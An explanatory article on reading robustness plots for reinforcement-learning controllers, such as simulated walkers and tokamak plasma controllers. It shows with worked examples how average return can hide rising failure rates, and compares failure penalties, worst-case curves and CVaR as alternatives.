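# Average return, tail risk and constraint violations in controller robustness plots

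## What does a controller robustness plot show?

A controller robustness plot shows how well a controller performs as the system it controls departs from the conditions the controller was designed or trained for. A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands for actuators, such as motor torques in a walking robot or coil voltages in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion research machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Engineers write some of these rules by hand. They produce others with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands in a simulator, receives a score, and adjusts the rule toward whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning, a controller is called a "policy", which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define as a possibly randomised rule for selecting actions.

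The horizontal axis shows the size of a change to the system, such as a heavier body, a more slippery floor or a slower sensor. The vertical axis shows a measure of performance, which is an average in most published plots of learned controllers.

Testers vary the conditions because a good score under training conditions is weak evidence of good performance under others. *ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents design controllers, compares two controllers for a simulated two-legged walker. One matched the score of a controller trained with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, but survived none of four perturbations (deliberate changes to the simulated system). The other reached only 69% of that score but survived all four.

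### One robot, one changed mass

Many of these plots use Walker2D, a simulated robot that moves only in a vertical plane and has two legs, a torso and six motorised joints. Each test run, called an episode, starts with the robot upright. The controller then drives the robot until it falls or the episode reaches a time limit, commonly 1,000 time steps.

At every step the simulator issues a reward, which is a numerical score for that step. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) defines the reward for the hopper, a one-legged relative of the walker, as forward speed plus a bonus of 1 for staying up, minus a small penalty for motor effort. The sum of the rewards in one episode is the return. A hopper that travels at speed 1.5 for the full 1,000 steps collects about 2,500 before the effort penalty, and *EPOpt* treats a return above 2,500 as a rough sign that the hopper got through the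 episode without falling. If the same hopper falls at step 200, its return is only about 500, because it collects no more rewards after the fall, although the formula has no penalty for the fall itself.

A fall is a failure, a yes-or-no event that the tester defines in advance. For the hopper, one sign of a fall is a torso height below 0.7. Falls and low returns often occur together, but they are separate measurements, and a curve of average returns does not show the number of falls.

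Now change the robot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained their walker with a torso mass of 3.53 and then tested it with other masses. Stepping a perturbation through a range like this, while the controller stays fixed, is a sweep. It goes as follows:

1. Freeze the controller, so that it learns nothing more during the test.
2. Set the torso mass to the first value in the range.
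3. Run N episodes, each from a slightly different random start, and record the returns.
4. Average the N returns and plot the result above that mass.
5. Move to the next mass and repeat. The line through the points is the robustness curve.

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a suite of standard robustness tests, distinguishes robustness from resilience because a robust controller keeps its performance without further training.

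*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives a simple example. It multiplies the walker's mass by eleven factors, from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, and does the same separately for inertia, friction and motor torque. Factors from 0.8 to 1.2 count as inside the training range. The other six, three at each end, lie outside it and are usually the interesting ones.

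The number of episodes per point varies by paper. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 20 episodes for each of five separately trained controllers, or 100 in total. Zouitine and colleagues use five episodes for each of ten such controllers, or 50 in total. They also vary three properties at once, on an evenly spaced grid of values. When two properties vary, the curve becomes a heatmap, with, for example, mass on one axis and friction on the other.

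### Three averages in one curve

The recipe above contains one average. Published curves usually contain two, and headline scores often three.

The average over episodes covers runs that have the same controller and robot mass and differ only in random factors, such as the starting posture or sensor noise. It estimates how well that particular controller would perform in the long run on a robot of that mass.

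The plot then shows an average over training seeds. A training seed is the random number that fixes one training run, and the same algorithm with a different seed produces a different, sometimes very different, controller. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 controllers with one algorithm on a toy problem about driving a weak car up a hill. The average return was about −425, but hardly any controllers scored close to that, because most came out near −450 and a minority near −250. The seed average is still sensible to report for comparing algorithms, but it is less useful to an operator who has to install one controller, because it includes controllers that will never be installed.

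*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports an average walking speed of 0.31 m/s for a rival training method and adds that two of that method's seeds collapsed, at 12 and 52 seconds. Without that remark, the average would suggest that the robot simply walks slowly.

Averaging over parameter values reduces the whole curve to a single number. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define their robustness metric this way in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. Every five training iterations, they sweep properties such as mass and friction over a preset range and average the return across all the combinations. Their training curves show only this average, but they also print heatmaps for the finished controllers, where a reader can find the bad combinations.

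This third average depends on the range tested, which has nothing to do with the controller. In the suite by Zouitine and colleagues, the walker's torso mass runs from 0.1 to 5.0, and the training value is 3.53. About 29% of that range lies within a fifth of the training value. In the eleven-point mass sweep described above, five of the eleven points (45%) do. A controller that walks well only near its training mass would therefore score better on the eleven-point sweep than on the suite, even though its behavior is the same. Neither grid weights the masses by how likely a real robot is to have them.

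### What the shaded band stands for

The shaded band around most robustness curves only sometimes shows the range of outcomes to expect, though readers tend to assume it does. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains the main distinction: a standard deviation describes how much separate runs vary, while a 95% confidence interval describes how uncertain the estimate of their mean is. As researchers add runs, the standard deviation settles at its true value, but the width of the confidence interval shrinks toward zero even if the controllers are erratic.

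The size of the difference is easy to work out from a published result. In one of their experiments Wu and colleagues report a robustness score of 263.5 for a running walker, with a standard deviation of 46.2 over five seeds. The same five numbers could produce any of these bands:

| Band around the mean of 263.5 | Half-width | With more seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 46 | settles at the true spread |
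| Standard error (standard deviation divided by √5) | 21 | shrinks |
| 95% interval, normal approximation | 40 | shrinks |
| 95% interval, Student's t (wider, to allow for few seeds) | 57 | shrinks |

So the widest band is nearly three times as wide as the narrowest, though they look alike on the page. Under the author checklist printed with *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), papers should state clearly whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Readers need that statement for every figure, since the meaning can change within one paper. In *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, the shading is a standard deviation in one plot and a 95% interval in another.

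Some authors instead shade from the worst seed to the best, and Rajeswaran and colleagues shade from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the returns. These bands need not be symmetric around the mean, which helps when results are lopsided. On a hopper task, one setting in the same experiment by Wu and colleagues gives a mean of 131.8 with a standard deviation of 143.5. A band of one standard deviation either side would extend below zero, although rewards in the standard version of the task are never negative.

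Two cautions apply to all of them. The first is that results from a small number of seeds can be misleading. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that produced a very bad controller in about 5% of training runs. Ten runs have roughly a 60% chance of including none of these, and their own sample of ten included none. As a result, the mean was too high, the spread was too small, and several standard confidence intervals missed the true mean. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the mean accurately. *Position* concludes from its own simulations that the usual resampled intervals need at least 100 seeds, while five is common.

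The order of averaging also matters. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a recent library and benchmark, averages the episodes within each seed, then reports the mean and standard deviation across seeds. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but the first average removes the differences between episodes, so the band doesn't show them. If every controller falls in one episode out of twenty, the seed averages are similar and the band is narrow.

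### How the average became the usual choice

In one of the two papers that set the pattern for these plots, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2016) trained three hopper controllers, each at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9), and plotted their returns over a range of masses. These hoppers fell over at even slightly different masses. A fourth controller, trained on masses drawn from a bell curve around 6, did well over the whole range. They likened their tests to those common in robust control, the older branch of engineering that designs for uncertain systems, so the idea of testing over a range of conditions predates learned controllers. They also showed how bad episodes went by including a percentile band and using the 10th percentile of returns as a stand-in for the worst case.

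In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained each robot against an adversary, a second learned program that applies forces to the robot to make it perform badly. They then plotted average reward and its standard deviation against torso mass and against friction. They had rejected the mean as a training goal in favour of a tail measure, arguing that many controllers trained for mean performance are likely to fail in a changed environment, but their plots still show the mean. Later authors reused the set-up. *Post-Hoc Robustness* perturbs torso mass and friction because Pinto and colleagues did, to avoid suspicion that the perturbations were chosen to suit its own method.

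The 2026 papers cited so far are a small sample, but they mostly report means, as does a recent standard reference, *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025). It is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, presented at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In a short passage on "robust metrics", Gu, Shi and colleagues explain that they usually report performance in the original, or deployment, environment. They list as alternatives risk-sensitive measures such as CVaR, and worst-case or average performance when the environment shifts, but they do not say when a tester should prefer one to another.

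Ranking controllers by their average or by their worst case can reverse the order. In the tests by Zouitine and colleagues, controllers trained on randomly varied physics had the best average over the mesh of parameter values, while controllers trained against the hardest physics did best at the worst parameter values. The second lead is uncertain because results varied so much between seeds.

Some authors no longer rely on average return alone. *MSK-Bench* (2026), which tests controllers for simulated human bodies with muscles, scores its robustness tests by success rate. *DiffCVaR* (2026) reports success, collision and timeout rates alongside average return. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that a controller with a good average across many attacks may still fail catastrophically under some of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)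 advises adding worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks.

Five statistics could take the place of the mean on the vertical axis, with the sweep otherwise unchanged:

- the worst case, the lowest return over a stated set of episodes, parameter values or adversarial disturbances;
- a quantile, the return that a chosen share of episodes, such as 10%, falls below;
- CVaR, or conditional value at risk, the average return of the worst chosen share of episodes;
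- the failure rate, the share of episodes that end in a failure;
- the violation count, the number of time steps or episodes in which a physical quantity passes its limit.

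## How can average return stay high while failures become common?

A failed episode usually earns part of what a successful one earns, and the average spreads the missing part over all the episodes that went well. If a share p of episodes fails, the mean return is a mixture of two averages:

mean = (1 − p) × success return + p × failure return

The success return is the average return over successful episodes, and the failure return is the average over failed ones. If p is the fraction of episodes that fail, then mean = success return − p × gap, where the gap is the success return minus the failure return. When p is small, p × gap is usually small too. For the earlier hopper, a fall at step 200 reduces the return by about 2,000 from the usual 2,500. If one episode in a hundred ends this way, the mean drops by about 20, which is less than 1%.

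### Two controllers

Suppose an engineer has to choose between two controllers for a robot and tests both with the robot's mass at its training value, 20% above it and 40% above it. Controller A is fast and returns 1,000 when it succeeds. Controller B is more cautious and returns 940. A failed episode returns 100 with either one. The figures are illustrative:

| Perturbation | A: failure rate | A: mean return | B: failure rate | B: mean return |
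|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 999.1 | 0.01% | 939.9 |
| 20% | 1% | 991.0 | 0.05% | 939.6 |
| 40% | 5% | 955.0 | 0.2% | 938.3 |

From the first row to the last, A's failure rate rises fifty-fold while its mean return drops by 4.4%, a change that looks nearly flat on a vertical axis starting at zero. A has the higher mean in every row, even though at 40% it fails 25 times as often as B. At that point, A's mean would stay above B's until A failed in almost 7% of episodes.

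A reader also cannot infer the failure rate from the mean. A controller that returns 955 in every episode without failing has the same mean as A at 40%. The return from successful episodes may change along the sweep, which the table leaves out for simplicity. If the heavier robot's successful episodes returned 1,050, A's mean at 40% would be 1,002.5, slightly higher than at the training mass, even though A would fail fifty times as often.

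### Noise as large as the drop

Differences this small are hard to measure as well as hard to see. At 20%, A fails in 1% of episodes. Even if every successful episode returns exactly 1,000, the standard deviation of a single episode's return is gap × √(p(1 − p)), or 900 × √(0.01 × 0.99), which is about 90. The mean of 100 episodes therefore has a standard error of about 9, which is as large as the drop in the true mean that the failures cause.

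Of all 100-episode tests of A at this point, 37% contain no failure and give a mean of exactly 1,000, so they show no loss. Another 37% contain one failure and give 991, 18% contain two and give 982, and the remaining 8% contain three or more. With 50 episodes, the total per point in the benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, 61% of tests would contain no failure. Reducing the standard error to a third of the drop takes about 900 episodes.

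These figures are optimistic because returns vary among real successful episodes. If those returns have a standard deviation of 150, the standard error of the average over 100 episodes is about 17, twice the drop. Counting failures avoids this second source of noise, since slightly slow and slightly fast walks both count as successes.

### What a failure costs in reward

In the example, a failure loses 90% of the return. Many real reward formulas penalize failure much less, especially when it comes late. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) trained a controller in a simulation of a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. The controller has to hold the plasma's stored thermal energy and its edge safety factor at their targets. The edge safety factor measures how the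 magnetic field lines wind around the plasma, which affects the plasma's stability.

An episode lasts up to 400 steps. The reward at each step is the product of two numbers, one for each quantity. Each number equals 1 when its quantity is on target and shrinks as the error grows, so a perfect episode returns 400. The episode ends early if the simulator's transport calculation breaks down or the stored energy leaves the range from 100 to 700 megajoules, and the failed step earns −1.

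Suppose that an otherwise perfect controller fails at step 390. It has collected 389, loses 1 for the failed step, and forfeits the last ten steps, which leaves 388, or 3% below the maximum. (The case is hypothetical, because every test episode of Choi and colleagues ran to the end.) If one episode in ten ended like this, the mean would drop from 400 to 398.8. The slope of the reward formula implies that a controller that never fails, but keeps the stored energy about 4 megajoules off target throughout, also collects roughly 388. Since the targets run from 150 to about 450 megajoules, losing the plasma near the end reduces the return about as much as a steady error of 1 to 3%.

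The return lost to a failure here depends mainly on how much of the episode remains. The same failure at step 200 would lose half the return. This makes little physical sense, because the heat and forces of a disruption don't depend on how soon the test was due to finish. Other tokamak rewards have the same structure. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a positive reward for the plasma's shape that never exceeds 1 and ends training episodes when the shape error passes 16 cm. The reward formula has no separate penalty for ending an episode this way.

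A bonus for reaching a goal can make average return even harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) simulates the start of discharges on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The plasma begins in contact with the inner wall and should move into a "diverted" shape, in which the magnetic field keeps it off the wall. Each of up to 1,200 steps earns at most 1 for accuracy, plus 1 once the plasma has diverted. A controller that diverts the plasma after 200 steps and loses it at step 700 could therefore earn 200 + 2 × 500 = 1,200, the same as one that never attempts the manoeuvre and keeps the plasma against the wall for the whole episode. Adishchev and colleagues point out that a controller that never diverts the plasma is still rewarded "comfortably". They sensibly report their tests by outcome; for example, the plasma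 was still diverted at the end of 58% of the 1,024 scenarios.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, chose a reward in which even the time of the failure drops out. Their controller keeps the plasma from drifting up or down. If Z is the distance from the midplane, the reward at each step is the reduction in that distance since the previous step, |Z(t−1)| − |Z(t)|. When these rewards are added up, every intermediate distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

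return = |Z(start)| − |Z(end)|

Two episodes with the same start and end distances earn the same total reward, even if the plasma sat still in one and swung up and down in the other. Training episodes stop when the distance reaches 50 mm or after 500 steps. Starting from 20 mm, a controller that centres the plasma exactly earns 20, and one that loses it earns −30, whether it does so at step 10 or step 490. The gap is therefore always about 50, however much damage the loss would do to the machine. A controller that loses the plasma in 10% of episodes and centres it exactly in the rest has a mean return of 15, the same as one that never loses the plasma but always finishes 5 mm off centre.

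The cancellation is exact only when the return is a plain sum of rewards. Xing and colleagues train on a discounted return, which multiplies later rewards by a shrinking factor, so a late loss counts for less. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Adishchev and colleagues use, a reward at step 400 has less than 2% of the weight of one at the start. For their tests on the machine, Xing and colleagues reported position errors and coil effort but not the return.

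### When an early end raises the score

In all these cases a failure lowers the return, but when rewards are negative, a failure can raise it. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step for energy and wear, and a complete episode lasts 1,000 steps. A complete episode returns −1,000, while one that ends in a fall at step 100 returns −100. The gap in the mixture formula is then negative, so a controller that falls this way in 5% of episodes has a mean of −955 and looks better than one that never falls.

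In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a motor had to balance a simulated pole upright (an inverted pendulum). When the rewards were costs, ending episodes at a fall created a false optimum, where the best available strategy was to end the episode as soon as possible. Using positive rewards, or adding an "alive bonus" for every step without a fall, removed the false optimum.

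The bonus must be the right size, however. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then tested it without any bonus. The walker did best after training with a bonus of 1. With no bonus, the learning algorithm struggled to find a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward. When the alive bonus makes up most of the return, the return tracks falls more closely but is a poor measure of how well the robot walks.

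The way a training method handles constraints can also weaken penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses a method that treats a constraint violation as a probability δ that the episode ends, and multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ. If a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for excessive power, its reward is −2. A violation with δ = 0.5 changes this to −1, so breaking the constraint improves the score. The paper avoids this by making every reward term non-negative and rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high use. Ending an episode early can then never increase the return, but a late failure still lowers it only slightly, as the arithmetic for Choi's reward shows.

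Average tracking error can similarly favour controllers that fail early. Researchers who train humanoid robots to copy recorded human motions usually report how far the robot's joints or body parts deviate from the recording. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) computes this error over all frames in which the controller is still "alive", and *HumanTracker* (2026) computes it over the executed part of each run. Suppose the error is 30 mm in the easy first half of a motion and 90 mm in the hard second half. A controller that completes the motion averages 60 mm, while one that falls at the halfway point averages 30 mm and looks twice as accurate.

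*Learning Expressive and Compositional Motion Representation via Spectral Skills* (2026) leaves failed episodes out of its reported errors. This removes half-finished runs but probably also the hardest motions, and the paper warns against comparing these errors between controllers with different success rates. All three report success rates next to the errors, so readers can check whether the rates differ. Jayanti, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) note in *HIGenNTO* that scoring a run only up to its termination favours controllers that fail early, and they instead let every attempt run to the end.

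### Does a large failure penalty repair the mean?

An obvious reply to all this is that the reward was wrong. If a fall or a disruption is a disaster, the designer should subtract a large number for it, and the mean will then take failures into account. For true means, computed from unlimited episodes, this is correct. Subtracting a penalty C from every failed episode widens the gap by C. The table shows what happens to the two controllers, with A's mean first and B's second:

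| Penalty per failure | 0% perturbation | 20% perturbation | 40% perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 / 940 | 991 / 940 | 955 / 938 |
| 1,000 | 998 / 940 | 981 / 939 | 905 / 936 |
| 10,000 | 989 / 939 | 891 / 935 | 455 / 918 |
| 100,000 | 899 / 930 | −9 / 890 | −4,045 / 738 |

With a penalty of 1,000, B is ahead only at 40%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 puts B ahead at 20% as well, and raising it to 100,000 puts B ahead everywhere. The curve for A now bends sharply downward, as it should.

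The penalty helps much less with sampling noise. A tester estimates the penalty term by multiplying C by the observed share of failures, so a larger C increases the estimate and its error by the same factor, and the relative error stays equal to that of the failure rate. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, gives this relative error as √((1 − p)/p) for a single sample, which grows without limit as failures become rarer. For N episodes, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives a relative variance that approaches 1/(pN), so the relative error is about 1/√(pN). At p = 1% and N = 100, that is about 100%.

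In the example, with a penalty of 10,000, A's true mean at 20% is 891, but a test of 100 episodes estimates it with a standard error of about 108. In the 37% of tests without a failure, A's measured mean is still 1,000. B can never score above 940, so A scores higher than B in all of those tests, however large the penalty.

A penalty does make failures easier to detect against the ordinary variation between successful episodes. With the standard deviation of 150 assumed earlier, the drop in average return caused by failures was about half the standard error. A penalty of 10,000 makes the drop about equal to the standard error. A larger penalty can't increase the ratio much further, because the mean is by then effectively a count of failures in different units.

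The second difficulty is that someone has to set the penalty. In the table, B overtakes A at a penalty of about 350 at 40% perturbation, 5,400 at 20% and 66,000 at the training mass. One team could reasonably pick 1,000 and another 100,000, and they would install different controllers.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how researchers had penalized crashes in reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine published reward functions, they could calculate the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and the return of a car that stays parked. The crash had the higher return in seven of the nine. They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would give a higher return. Even under the strictest function, that crash rate per kilometre was about 2,000 times their rough estimate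 for drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

Their test also applies to the running example. If a robot that stays switched off earns 0, then A is worth running even if it fails every time, because a failed episode still earns 100. If each failure incurs a penalty C, A is worth running as long as its failure rate stays below 1,000/(900 + C). Choosing a penalty therefore implicitly sets an acceptable failure rate. Even a penalty of 10,000 allows failures in about 9% of episodes, and one of 100,000 allows about 1%. An operator who tolerates one failure in 10,000 episodes would need a penalty of roughly ten million.

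Designers have a reason to keep penalties low during training. If the penalty for a crash is too large, a controller that still drives badly may learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The problem arises only in training, because a tester can apply any penalty to a frozen controller without changing what it has learned.

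A reward for speed also needs a penalty for failure. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), on shutting down plasmas at a Swiss tokamak, uses a reward meant to bring the plasma to a low current and stored energy as fast as possible without a disruption, within user-set limits on four plasma quantities. If a reward of this kind penalized every step before the goal, losing the plasma early would increase the return unless the penalty for a disruption exceeded the step penalties it avoided.

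*AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoid robots, derives the termination penalty from the learning program's own estimate of future return. On a stand-up task with five seeds, more episodes reached the time limit than with a hand-tuned penalty, and results varied less between seeds. This solves a training problem, but the penalty still comes from the scale of the reward and has no connection with the cost of repairing a robot.

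### A lower confidence bound in place of the mean

An earlier proposal was to leave the reward alone and change the statistic. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, start from a robot cook that makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. A second robot makes a decent breakfast every day and has the same expected return, though most people would probably prefer it. They suggest replacing the mean with a lower confidence bound:

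score = mean return − α × spread

The user chooses α, and α = 0 gives the ordinary mean. The measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between each episode's return and the median return.

Flageat and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Two of the algorithms were the widely used SAC and TD3. The third was an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a controller and moves towards those that score well, and the fourth was a version of it that also rewards consistency. The researchers added noise to the actions, starting state, observations, controller parameters or reward. They trained each algorithm with ten seeds and ran each controller for 256 episodes. The noise was the same in training and testing, so the study measured scatter under familiar conditions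 and was not a perturbation sweep.

In six of the ten combinations of robot and noise, SAC had the best mean but no longer ranked first once the ranking also included the spread. The consistency-seeking evolution strategy ranked first in five of those six, and TD3 in the other.

This score also requires its user to choose a weight, α, for the spread, and how far to trust these reversals depends on that choice. The weight was 2,000 for Ant and 200 for HalfCheetah. On Ant with noise in the starting state, SAC's mean was 7,269 and its spread only 1.7, yet the adjustment halved its score and put it behind a rival with a mean of 5,156. In the appendix to the longer version of the paper, *Beyond Expected Return* (2023), the spread is the standard deviation and α is 2, and the leader changes in only one of the ten cases.

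When failures are rare, the choice of spread measure matters more than α. The median absolute deviation is robust to outliers, which Flageat and colleagues count as an advantage because a few odd episodes can distort a small sample. But rare failures are outliers too, so this measure can fail to register them. If fewer than half the episodes fail and the rest all return the same amount, the median distance from the median is zero. Controller A's measured spread is then zero at all three perturbations, and its score equals its mean for every α.

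Such failures do increase the standard deviation. With α = 2, A scores 942, 812 and 563 at the three perturbations and B scores 923, 902 and 863, so B scores higher at 20% and 40%. These figures assume that the failure rates are known exactly. If A happens not to fail in a test of 100 episodes, its standard deviation is zero and its score is 1,000.

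## What do worst-case and CVaR curves add to the average?

Worst-case and CVaR curves plot a statistic of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. In the running example, this reverses the ranking of the two controllers at a perturbation where average return still favours the one that fails more. But both names are used for several different calculations, and a reader needs to know which one a plot shows.

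### Three results called the worst case

The simplest worst case is the lowest return among N sampled episodes, which depends on N as well as on the controller. At 20% perturbation, a test of 10 episodes has about a 10% chance of including one of controller A's failures, so the lowest return is usually 1,000. With 500 episodes the chance is over 99%, so the lowest return is almost certainly 100. Adding episodes can lower the score but never raise it, so two controllers are comparable only if N is the same for both. With unlimited testing, A and B would both score 100 at every perturbation, because both sometimes fail.

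Benchmarks more often report the lowest mean over a grid of parameter values, as Zouitine and colleagues do. This measure takes the worst case over masses or frictions, but the return at each value is still an average over episodes. In the running example, the lowest mean over the three perturbations is 955 for A and 938 for B. A therefore has the better worst case by this measure, even though it fails in one episode out of 20 at the perturbation where its mean is lowest.

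Noise biases the worst-case score downward. Suppose a controller has the same true mean return at eleven masses, and each measured mean has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 9. The lowest of the eleven measured means will be about 14 below the true mean on average. A finer grid with the same number of episodes per point increases the bias.

The remaining kind of worst case comes from an adversary, a program that searches a stated set of conditions for those in which the controller does badly. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (ICLR 2019 workshop), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested this approach on agents that had to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes. Such agents had recently reached human-level performance on average. The search varied the structure of the maze and found layouts, some surprisingly simple,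 in which the agents never reached the goal. The failures also carried over to other agents, even ones with significantly different architectures. The agents are long out of date, but the lesson about testing still applies, because an average over randomly generated mazes had not revealed these failures.

Searching can also be much faster than sampling. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), random testing took a median of about 110,000 episodes to find a case in which a simulated humanoid fell, while an adversary took 33. Because the adversary picks the conditions, its success doesn't show how often the humanoid would fall in ordinary use. The lowest return it finds is only an upper bound on the worst-case return in the set, since a better search might find a lower one.

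### Attacks on sensor readings

How much depends on the quality of the search is clear from *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, a 2026 paper about false sensor readings. The robot itself stays the same. At every step, an adversary may shift each reading by up to a fixed amount, and it tries to make the return as low as possible. The paper's training method, Advis, estimates the return under such an attack from episodes that ordinary training has already produced:

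1. Calculate how far the controller's output could move if the readings shifted within the allowed range.
2. Use these limits to approximate a worst-case controller, which makes good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as the shifts allow.
3. For each recorded episode, divide the probability of its actions under the worst-case controller by their probability under the real one.
4. Average the recorded returns, using these ratios as weights.

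This needs no extra episodes, but the estimate is noisy because the ratio for a whole episode is a product over its steps and can become tiny or enormous. Advis therefore works on short stretches of an episode and increases the allowed shift gradually during training.

The paper's final scores come from real attacks, with 2,328 adversaries trained against each controller, compared with 30 to 200 in typical earlier work. The settings that gave the strongest adversaries against one controller were often ineffective against another, so a controller can look robust simply because nobody tuned an attack to it.

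Results on the simulated walker show how far average and worst-case returns can diverge. Of six training methods, the one with the best undisturbed return (6,403) had the lowest return under its strongest attack (185). Advis had the best worst-case return of the six (2,155, with a standard deviation of 1,463) and an undisturbed return of 4,627.

Even these worst cases are averages, each taken over 1,000 episodes of an attack. The paper reports the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the returns. If a controller fell in one out of five episodes under some attack, the reported figure could exclude all of those falls.

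### From the quantile to CVaR

The quantile and CVaR lie between the mean and the lowest return, and both depend on a chosen share α of the episodes. In the lecture slides *Safe RL*, Petrik (2023) gives the example of a 20% quantile of −1.2, which means the return is at least −1.2 in 80% of episodes. In finance and in many papers on control, the quantile is called "value at risk" (VaR).

The quantile marks where the tail begins but does not measure how bad the returns beyond that point are. Controller A's 5% quantile is 1,000 at both 0% and 20% perturbation because fewer than 5% of its episodes fail. It would still be 1,000 if each failed episode returned minus one million.

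CVaR does take account of those returns, because it averages over the whole of the worst fraction α. To estimate it from N episodes:

1. Sort the returns from lowest to highest.
2. Take the lowest αN of them, which is five if N is 100 and α is 5%.
3. Average these. If αN is not a whole number, the last return gets only a fractional weight. With 50 episodes, αN is 2.5, so the two lowest returns count fully, the third counts half, and the divisor is 2.5.

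If one of 100 episodes of A fails, the five lowest returns are one 100 and four 1,000s, and the CVaR estimate is 820. If none fails, the estimate is 1,000, so estimating CVaR takes enough episodes to catch the failures, just as estimating the mean does. When α is 1/N, the estimate is the lowest sampled return, so the "worst of N episodes" estimates CVaR at a level that changes with the number of episodes.

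Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. This works when returns vary continuously, but Petrik warns that it is wrong for discrete returns. For A at 20% perturbation, the 5% quantile is 1,000. Every return is at or below 1,000, so the shortcut gives the ordinary mean, 991. The following definition works in every case:

CVaR = the maximum over z of [ z − (average of max(z − return, 0)) / α ]

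For A at 20%, the maximum is at z = 1,000. The average shortfall below 1,000 is 0.01 × 900 = 9, so the result is 1,000 − 9/0.05 = 820, which matches the sorted list.

### CVaR of the two controllers

When every success returns one amount and every failure a lower amount, CVaR has a simple formula. The worst fraction α includes all the failures, which make up a share p of the episodes, and successes fill the remaining α − p. So if p is below α,

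CVaR = (p × failure return + (α − p) × success return) / α

and if p is α or more, CVaR equals the failure return. The formula can also be written as success return − (p/α) × gap. The mean has p in place of p/α, so at α = 5% a failure lowers CVaR by 20 times as much as it lowers the mean.

The table shows CVaR for the two controllers at several levels, with A first and B second:

| Level α | 0% perturbation | 20% perturbation | 40% perturbation |
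|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 999 / 940 | 991 / 940 | 955 / 938 |
| 20% | 996 / 940 | 955 / 938 | 775 / 932 |
| 5% | 982 / 938 | 820 / 932 | 100 / 906 |
| 1% | 910 / 932 | 100 / 898 | 100 / 772 |
| 0.1% | 100 / 856 | 100 / 520 | 100 / 100 |

At a CVaR level of 5%, A is ahead at the training mass and B is ahead at the other two points. While p is below α, CVaR works like a penalty for failure. For A, a 5% level has the same effect as subtracting about 17,000, which is 19 times the gap, from the return of each failed episode. In the earlier calculation, B overtook A at a penalty of 5,400 at 20% perturbation and 66,000 at the training mass. Because 17,000 is between these penalties, the ranking flips between those two points.

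CVaR has a defect at each end of its range. At one end, failures are much rarer than α, so the worst α of episodes are mostly successes, which dilute the effect of the failures on the average. At the training mass, B fails once in 10,000 episodes. Its worst 5% therefore contains one failure for every 499 successes, and CVaR is 938.3, compared with 940 if B never failed. If B's failure rate rose tenfold, CVaR would drop to 923, a change of less than 2%.

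At the other end, the curve saturates. A's CVaR at 5% is 100 at 40% perturbation, where 5% of episodes fail, and it would still be 100 if half of all episodes failed. A CVaR curve that drops and then flattens may make it look as if the controller has stopped getting worse when its failure rate is still rising.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) analyses saturation as a problem for training. Some methods improve a controller using only the worst 1 to 5% of its episodes, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did with the worst 10% for their hoppers. In one maze task, 90% of a controller's episodes ended with the same low return, so the worst 5% were all equally bad and the training program had no better episodes among them to learn from. The paper's remedy is to start at α = 100% and lower it gradually. A tester can similarly plot several levels of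 α, or plot the failure rate itself.

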